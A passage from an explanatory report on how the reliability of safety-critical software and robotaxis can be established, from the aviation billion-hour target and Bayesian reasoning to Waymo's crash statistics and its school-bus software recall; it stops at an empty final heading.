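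The billion-hour figure comes from aviation. Engineers must make catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*) put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which allows no more than roughly one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

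Under the flat prior, even a 50–50 forecast of a billion safe hours requires a billion hours of testing, which would take one copy about 115,000 years and 1,000 copies running at once more than a century. The rule of three requires three billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reached a similar conclusion for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure was 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would be too few to give a satisfactory estimate.

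Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so removing each one helps less. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

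Faster computers have made it possible to simulate much more testing. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this but thought their basic message still held. They wrote that with enough simulated hours, the main doubts become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program marking each run as a success or failure is correct; more hours do not help settle either doubt.

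When regulators certify aircraft, they rely on engineers' examination of the design as well as on tests. The safety record of those aircraft suggests that regulators are right to certify them.

### What prior understanding adds

Bertolino and Strigini described two extreme positions on critical software. The "statistical" position requires inference from realistic testing or operation, while the "perfectionist" position requires convincing signs that the software has no defects. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. It starts with a degree of confidence that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question, then assumes the worst about what happens if it does have such a fault.

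Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the formula. Let *p* be the prior confidence that there is no fault, and let *s* be the chance that a faulty system would get through *n* hours of testing anyway. At a constant failure rate, a faulty system gets through the test and a further 10*n* hours with probability s^11. The forecast after a clean test is then

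P(no failure in the next 10n hours) = [p + (1 − p)s^11] / [p + (1 − p)s]

Nobody knows *s*, so an approver uses the value that gives the lowest forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this is safe, because spreading the doubt over many possible failure rates can't give a lower forecast than putting it all on the worst one.

With 95% confidence, the formula simplifies to (19 + s^11)/(19 + s). Setting its derivative to zero gives 209s^10 + 10s^11 = 19, which puts the minimum at *s* ≈ 0.784. The chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is therefore at least 96.4%, compared with 9% under the flat prior.

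The worst fault is one that causes a failure about once every 4*n* hours. It has a 78% chance of going undetected in the *n*-hour test and a 91% chance of causing a failure in the next 10*n* hours. A more frequent fault would probably have shown up already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer.

The same formula gives these minimum forecasts for other starting points:

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Next *n* hours | Next 10*n* hours | Any length of time |
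|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |
| None (flat prior) | 50% | 9.1% | 0% |

The last column shows how much of the result comes from the prior. A system without the fault never fails in that way, so an approver who is 95% confident that the fault is absent can forecast 95% survival over any period without testing. Testing for *n* hours cuts the greatest chance of failure in the next 10*n* hours from 5% to 3.6%. That reduction is useful, but most of the confidence in the forecast comes from examining the design, and the forecast is wrong if the 95% figure is wrong.

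This kind of confidence is also fragile, because one failure of the relevant kind proves that a fault exists, which reduces *p* to zero and invalidates the forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches normal engineering practice. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers withdraw it, repair it and argue for its safety again.

### Bootstrapping and Koopman's objection

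A tenfold extension is still far short of a billion hours, but aviation can manage with it because aircraft accumulate those hours gradually. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how approvers could "bootstrap" from one period of service to the next. At first they need confidence only in the early months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a forecast for a larger fleet over the next period.

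In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year of service is 100,000 hours. Given strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that year, and that much testing is entirely feasible. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification works in practice. They proposed to test the theory by asking certifiers what levels of confidence they would assign and whether they found the account plausible.

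Researchers have since adapted the method to cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of deployment to a conservative forecast for a limited period. Keeping the early fleet small limits the harm if the forecast is wrong.

Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. That confidence matters because, under the flat prior, a company that keeps extending its operations until it has doubled its record faces a 50% chance of failure at each doubling. Each success makes the next stage look as reasonable as the last, yet the company's chance of getting through ten doublings is 1 in 1,024.

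Koopman also points out that early users bear more risk. If each stage lasts ten times as long as the whole record before it, the 3.6% limit applies to each new stage, but later stages are longer, so the limit on the risk per hour is 11 times higher in the first stage than in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear more risk, but consider this ethically sound if the initial risk is already tolerable and experience then reduces it. That is a fair answer for passengers who choose to fly, but less convincing for pedestrians near an early robotaxi, who didn't choose to take part and may never use one.

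### What could justify 95% confidence in a learned system

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the prior. An organisation may have built a series of similar products by the same process, all of which proved free of faults. Or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch, and so how likely it is that none remain.

The first source needs more history than most developers have. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who begins with no opinion about a process, and then sees it succeed in all *n* attempts, should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in 18 attempts. The products also have to be comparable, and even if people used a past product for a long time and never found a fault, nobody can be certain it had none.

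The difficulty is greater for machine learning. Engineers can trace each part of conventional aircraft software to a requirement, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training examples. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand such a system's inner workings well enough, though in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) they call this seldom feasible. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) likewise developed their work on the "probability of perfection" only for systems simple enough that they might be perfect, and only for a specific operating environment.

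A driverless car doesn't meet that description. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that self-driving software has already failed with fatal results, so assessors should assume a failure rate above zero and aim for "safe enough". The mathematics still works if "no fault" is replaced with "a failure rate close to zero", as Strigini and Povyakalo do. If an approver is 95% confident that the rate is at most one failure per 1,000*n* hours, the minimum forecast for the next 10*n* hours falls only slightly, to about 95.4%. But the approver then needs grounds for believing that the rate is about 3,000 times lower than the upper limit the rule of three gives for *n* clean hours.

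Some engineers try to avoid the problem by pairing the learned system with a simpler safety subsystem that conventional methods can verify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calls this approach part of the solution.

An approver who can't be 95% confident that a vehicle has no dangerous fault might still become 95% confident that it doesn't have one particular fault, such as ignoring crossing guards. Evidence of understanding suits this narrower claim, because a tester can vary the guard's height, clothing and position and check that the vehicle still stops. But the forecast then covers only injuries caused by that fault. To cover the whole vehicle, the approver would need a complete list of the distinctions the vehicle has to draw.

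Even in aviation, software can do exactly what its designers asked and still kill people if they overlooked a situation that mattered. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. Accidents have come from flaws in the requirements, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

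### When the mix of situations changes

All these forecasts assume that future conditions resemble past ones. If conditions change, an approver has to decide how much of the old record still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. In its example, a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter continues there in summer with the same software, but difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%.

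The assessor wants to show that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Before any driving, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is no more than 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as about 120 summer scenarios would give.

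More winter driving would help less and less, because its value as evidence about summer depends on the assessor's belief that summer is no worse. That belief needs some justification beyond the winter record. An assessor with only a summer record would not start out believing that winter is no worse.

The delivery vehicles A and B show what can happen when an approver relies on the total instead. To use invented figures, suppose that scenes with a crossing guard make up 0.1% of the miles. A causes 1 injury per million miles elsewhere and 1,001 per million miles in guard scenes. B causes 2 per million miles everywhere. Human drivers cause 5, and for simplicity their rate doesn't depend on the mix. Weighting each rate by its share of the miles gives the totals:

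| Injuries per million miles | Guard scenes are 0.1% of miles | Guard scenes are 1% of miles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,001 = 2 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,001 = 11 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| Human drivers | 5 | 5 |

At first, both vehicles have injury rates 60% lower than human drivers. A's operator then moves it to the school run, where guard scenes rise to 1% of its miles. Its software hasn't changed, but its injury rate climbs to more than twice the human rate. A exceeds the human rate once guard scenes make up more than 0.4% of its miles. On routes with no guards, A would be the better choice, with half as many injuries as B.

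If the operator records only miles and injuries on the original routes, no amount of driving will distinguish A from B. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove the general result that when two possible states of the world produce the same distribution of data, more data of the same kind can't show which one is real, however powerful the analysis. The approver needs a different kind of observation or some outside knowledge.

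Recording whether a guard was present would be enough to reveal A's flaw. In 3 million miles, each vehicle would drive 3,000 miles in guard scenes, where A would injure about three people and B would almost certainly injure nobody. This is still outcome evidence, but somebody has to decide in advance to record guards, and A has to injure people before the difference shows up.

Showing that B is safe around guards is much harder. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean miles give an upper limit of 1,000 injuries per million miles, which is almost exactly A's rate. Lowering the limit to the human rate of 5 would take 600,000 clean miles in guard scenes, and B would have to drive 600 million miles in total on the original routes to accumulate them. The record probably wouldn't stay clean, because B's true rate implies about one injury over that distance.

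A tester with a stop sign and an empty road could find A's fault in an afternoon without injuring anybody. If B stopped in all of 300 varied trials, the rule of three would put its chance of failing to stop at no more than about 1% per encounter, provided the trials resembled real crossings.

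## Crash and disengagement records of self-driving cars

Driverless fleets have now driven far enough to produce useful evidence about injuries. For years, though, California's main public statistic on how well test vehicles drove was disengagements, in which a test driver or the system ends automated driving and a person takes over. The state began requiring companies to report disengagements in 2014 and replaced the requirement in 2026.

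### Why California dropped disengagement counts

Under the old rule, each company with a testing permit gave California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual list of disengagements, with the location and conditions of each. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV warned against using these reports to rank companies by test miles per disengagement, describing them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

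The same software will have fewer disengagements on quiet suburban roads than in central San Francisco. It will have more if the company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt than if it tells them to wait, even though early takeovers are safer. The definition of a disengagement was also unclear. The California DMV's announcement described the rule as covering takeovers prompted by technical failures "or other concerns", but its *Final Statement of Reasons* described the same rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The department concluded that the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. The counts also left out commercial service, because companies with deployment permits didn't have to report disengagements.

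The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Depending on the permit, companies now report:

- **System failures**, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations**, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck.
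- **Hard braking.** The department's February proposal defined this as losing at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Crashes and miles driven**, in commercial service as well as in testing.

Police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations since 1 July 2026. According to Inside Global Tech, a company has 72 hours to respond.

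The mileage requirement may be the most useful change, because a crash count is hard to interpret without mileage. Hard braking is easier to define than a disengagement, but its frequency still depends on the route, and a car may brake hard for a child who runs out or for a hazard that isn't there. The narrower definition of a system failure could also leave out informative events. If a test driver stops a car that hasn't detected a crossing guard, nothing has necessarily malfunctioned, so the company might not report it. The old count would have included that event, along with many trivial ones.

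Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy a car. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is probably below 60 per million miles, while the human benchmark where Waymo operates is under 4 per million. The test miles can expose a very bad system, but most of the justification for deploying a good one has to come from the safety case that the rules also require.

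### How a crash comparison is made

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes far more data than other American robotaxi companies. Waymo describes its method on its safety data page, and the steps are roughly these:

1. **Count the driverless miles.** Waymo uses only miles without a human driver. It had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.
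2. **Choose crashes that both sides record.** A federal order has made companies report very minor collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, leaving aside those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People rarely call the police about these. Waymo therefore compares crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious or fatal injury, whoever was at fault.
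3. **Use the same unit.** In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 would make the fleet look much more dangerous than it is.
4. **Match the roads.** The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. Waymo then weights it by where its own cars drive.
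5. **Correct for unreported crashes.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate.
6. **Calculate the uncertainty.** Waymo treats crashes as random events at a constant rate and gives a 95% confidence interval.

The weighting in step 4 works like the formula for the overall rate of harm in the first section, with areas in place of situations. If human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre, their city average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human benchmark of 4.8.

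The correction in step 5 raises Waymo's advantage in injury crashes only from about 74% to 82%. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so human drivers probably look slightly safer in those comparisons than they are.

These are the results through June 2026. The percentages are Waymo's. The expected and actual counts follow from its published reductions, and the intervals come from applying the method in step 6 to those counts, treating the human rate as exactly known:

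| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. However, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference in injury crashes.

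Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The advantage is smaller when one vehicle runs into the back of another (88 injury crashes, compared with an expected 169), which makes sense because a robotaxi has limited control over the driver behind it.

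Some known differences between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark remain. The benchmark's mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for judging whether the cars reduce injuries today, but the UK standard of a "careful and competent" driver is harder to meet. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

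The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. Miller quotes a report by the group Impact NYC, which says Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but significantly more that kill or seriously injure someone. Miller disputes the finding. Waymo counts one such crash per 90 million miles driven by its cars, so the for-hire fleet would need an extraordinarily good record to beat it on the same definition.

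The method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways took a wrong route onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Police data also leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched, so the comparison is consistent, but it can miss harm that a badly placed vehicle causes to others.

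### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for under-reporting by filtering the companies' crash reports rather than raising the human crash rate. They read the reports and kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they kept any crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually dropped one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

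IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 met the test, and that 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. Over about 50 million miles, driverless Waymos had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the same rates. The reduction was 68% overall and 81% for injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

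Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues found that drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, despite the common worry that cautious robotaxis brake so abruptly that other people run into them.

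The study's researchers made their judgments independently, but some of their data came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the reports of its own crashes. They also say that people can't keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies, which Waymo summarises. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, in case newer vehicles explained its advantage. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Waymo's involvement makes these studies less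 independent than the IIHS one.

Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and somebody hit it from a different direction in another 24. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting a person or vehicle in circumstances where the Waymo could plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph. Most of Waymo's other apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. This pattern helps explain the low injury rate, though Waymo wrote the crash narratives itself.

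### Deaths, other companies and total driving

News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving Waymos, and the Waymo did not clearly cause the death in any of them. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes the first two. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo, killing someone in another car. In a later crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes the third, in Dallas in August 2026, in which a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

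The first two deaths led to a public argument about how to calculate the fatality rate. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a simple calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley. Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is about one per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

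The journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote the reply in The Argument, objected that the two figures measure different things. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200,000 miles, but each car was in a fatal crash after only 100,000. Most fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so vehicles are involved in fatal crashes more often than people die in them. Piper calculates that human-driven cars are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo's record slightly better.

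Piper is right about the units, but the data are still insufficient to settle the question. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce 4.8 involvements. If the two crashes described in The Argument are the only ones in that record, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 14% of the time. The benchmark is also national and includes freeways. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Philip Koopman, the engineer who objected to bootstrapping in the previous section, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that total at its current 4 million miles a week.

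Much less is known about other companies. American companies didn't have to report their mileage to the federal regulator, and only Waymo volunteered it, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the others. Understanding AI notes that Tesla removes most of the important details from its crash reports. dshr (2026) quotes Fred Lambert's claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. That may be right, but the figure would need the same adjustments as Waymo's to be reliable. In China, Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but the government publishes no crash data.

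A low crash rate per mile also does not guarantee fewer crashes in total. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30% would raise crashes by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo replies that, with crashes down by more than 80%, driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates the increase needed, because at 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 5.5 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. Even if half their miles are empty, they are well below that.

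Whether robotaxis reduce crash risk overall depends on how passengers would have travelled otherwise. If someone takes a robotaxi instead of a train, the trip doesn't replace a car journey, and every mile adds some risk. The crash data don't show how often that happens.

### The dispute over what the record justifies

In late 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* for expanding self-driving cars rapidly. He thinks Waymo's record is now like that of a treatment that works so well in a trial that doctors stop early, because it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the previous year, and he told NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* that the crashes Waymo avoids include those that cause some of the worst injuries surgeons see. Asked about robotaxis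 that had passed stopped school buses, he called the problem serious but said that human drivers do this hundreds of thousands of times a year and that a software update can correct a whole fleet.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets this beside the opposite argument. A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence* says that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted and investigated, and that a drug company couldn't excuse the deaths by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

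The second comparison describes trials poorly. People die in cancer trials whether or not they receive the new drug, and their deaths count against the drug only if more people die with it than without it. The comparison works better as an argument about consent and investigation. Pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part, and each death is worth investigating even when the total is falling.

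One weakness of Slotkin's comparison is that nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo or to human drivers. This would matter more if the effect were small, but it is hard to think of an uncontrolled difference that could produce an 82% reduction. A bigger weakness is that Waymo changes its software and moves to different roads, whereas after a drug trial, doctors give the same drug to similar patients. The record therefore strongly supports expanding the same service in similar places, but it is much weaker support for speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles in general, because most of them aren't Waymos.

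Schneier also cited Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates. The estimates still apply to deaths, but Waymo has already driven enough miles to detect even a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and its actual reduction is much larger.

Zipper's best argument is that outsiders depend on what Waymo chooses to share. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and wanted controlled experiments. The IIHS study, published six months later, addresses part of this objection. Piper's reply at the time, which is fair as far as crashes are concerned, was that anyone can download Waymo's crash data and that Timothy Lee of Understanding AI could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash statistics.

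The data don't include how often Waymo's remote staff help its cars. Waymo says the staff give the system extra information in unusual situations, and an outside auditor found that the programme follows industry practice. The crash record therefore reflects the performance of the cars and the remote staff together. If Waymo had many more cars per remote worker, its past record might not be a good guide to how safe the cars would be.

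Koopman also pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their miles in California, so there is often nobody inside to be hurt. Piper and Waymo both reply that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deploy are down by the same 82%. Pedestrian injuries, which don't depend on passengers either, are down by even more. The empty miles therefore probably explain little of the difference.

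The central disagreement is whether injury rates can be used to predict death rates. Piper argues that when an outcome is very rare, researchers normally study a more common one, and that cars with far fewer serious crashes will very likely kill fewer people. A substitute measure can mislead, as it did in the CAST trial of heart drugs, but injuries and deaths in crashes have largely the same causes, so the link between them is much closer than the one between extra heartbeats and sudden death. For Waymo's cars to match the human death rate, their injury crashes would have to be more than five times as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers.

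By Waymo's definition, the two fatal crashes in The Argument should be among its three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence about deaths than it seems. Data on injury and airbag crashes, which are much more numerous, better support Piper's prediction. At least for Waymo on city streets, that evidence makes Piper's conclusion more reasonable than Zipper's claim that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash.

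Koopman raised a different objection in a reply to a reader of his newsletter. He apparently wrote that it will be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect overall safety at scale. Until then, he expects society to compare them with human drivers one incident at a time, even though that isn't the best method on a purely utilitarian view. This is mostly a prediction about the public, and it may well be right, but it doesn't show that someone whose injury Waymo prevented should count for less than someone in a well-publicised incident.

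### Whether the rates held as Waymo expanded

Waymo's reported reductions in crashes have barely changed. In March, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes over 170 million miles. In June, it reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% over 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and the latest figures are 95%, 82% and 82%.

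These are running totals, so years of good driving could hide a recent decline. Subtracting the totals Waymo published for the period to December 2025 isolates the following six months, when the record grew by about 100 million miles, including all of Waymo's miles in Atlanta. On those added miles, Waymo had roughly 64 injury crashes, compared with about 360 expected from human drivers, which is again a reduction of 82%. It apparently had no new crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 20 expected, although that count could rise because Waymo waits for police reports before classifying some cases.

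Fleet growth can make a stable record look as if it is worsening. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile fell.

The figures for each area show how much the percentages depend on the human benchmark:

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
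|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its cars do better against the human benchmark in San Francisco than in Phoenix because San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times as high. The Atlanta result is encouraging because Waymo added that city recently and its roads are different. Austin no longer looks like the exception that IIHS found, at least for injuries.

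But Waymo adds a city to these charts only once it has driven enough miles there for a comparison, so they leave out its newest cities, where a problem with unfamiliar conditions would be most likely to appear. Las Vegas and Dallas are both missing. In Las Vegas, an SUV hit one of Waymo's newer vehicles from behind in July 2026, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. The August death was in Dallas. Single crashes are almost no evidence of a crash rate, but these two show that Waymo's published totals no longer cover all its driving.

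Freeways and snow are bigger changes. Liu told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Piper's answer, that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, defends the existing comparison well but doesn't help predict results at 65 mph. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor the human benchmark includes it. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that Waymos were already driving in Denver by August 2026. For a Denver winter, the 271 million miles are evidence of how the cars handle pedestrians and junctions, but not of how they drive on ice.

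A software update can change how every car in a fleet drives at once. Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software versions, but Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that it tests each release before using it and that splitting the record by version would weaken the statistics.

If the safety record had to restart after a software update, Waymo could replace the evidence on injuries much sooner than the evidence on deaths. An update that reached the whole fleet and made it as dangerous as human drivers would raise injury crashes from about 3 a week to about 15, which Waymo would notice almost immediately. By the rule of three, three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that the new version was better than human drivers on that measure. Showing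 the same for deaths would take about 60 weeks without a fatal crash, and another major update would probably arrive first.

Even frequent resets would reveal only faults that injure people often enough to change the injury rate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, a fault that nobody could have found from its published injury rates.

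## Incidents in which a system missed an essential distinction

A video from Atlanta and cameras on Austin's school buses revealed the fault instead. Federal investigators then had to find out what caused it. Investigating a single event can show why a system failed and which other situations might trigger the same failure, but not how often the failure happens, because investigators only look into events that somebody noticed. Later events can test the explanation, since removing the cause should end the failures if the explanation is complete.

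### How the school bus fault came about

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was letting children off with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo approached from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down the other side past the stop arm.

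NHTSA opened an investigation the following month because of that one event. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. In Austin, bus cameras filmed 19 violations from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The school district wrote that in one of them the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

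Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car moved off to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

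The feature that keeps cars out of the way already existed, but Waymo says it caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August. That release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

If Waymo is right, these cars recognised that the school bus was stopped rather than parked. They detected its signals and responded to them, but then followed a different rule. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition this is still a failure of understanding, because recognising the bus did not control what the car did. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed the fault.

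Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed new software across the fleet so that its vehicles no longer put clearing the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. A week later Topka, NHTSA's head of defects investigation, asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

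The recall report lists no collisions and 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin alone had filmed 19 violations by then, so Waymo had linked at most 12 of them to this fault. The rest may have had a different cause, or Waymo may not have traced them yet.

### What happened after the fix

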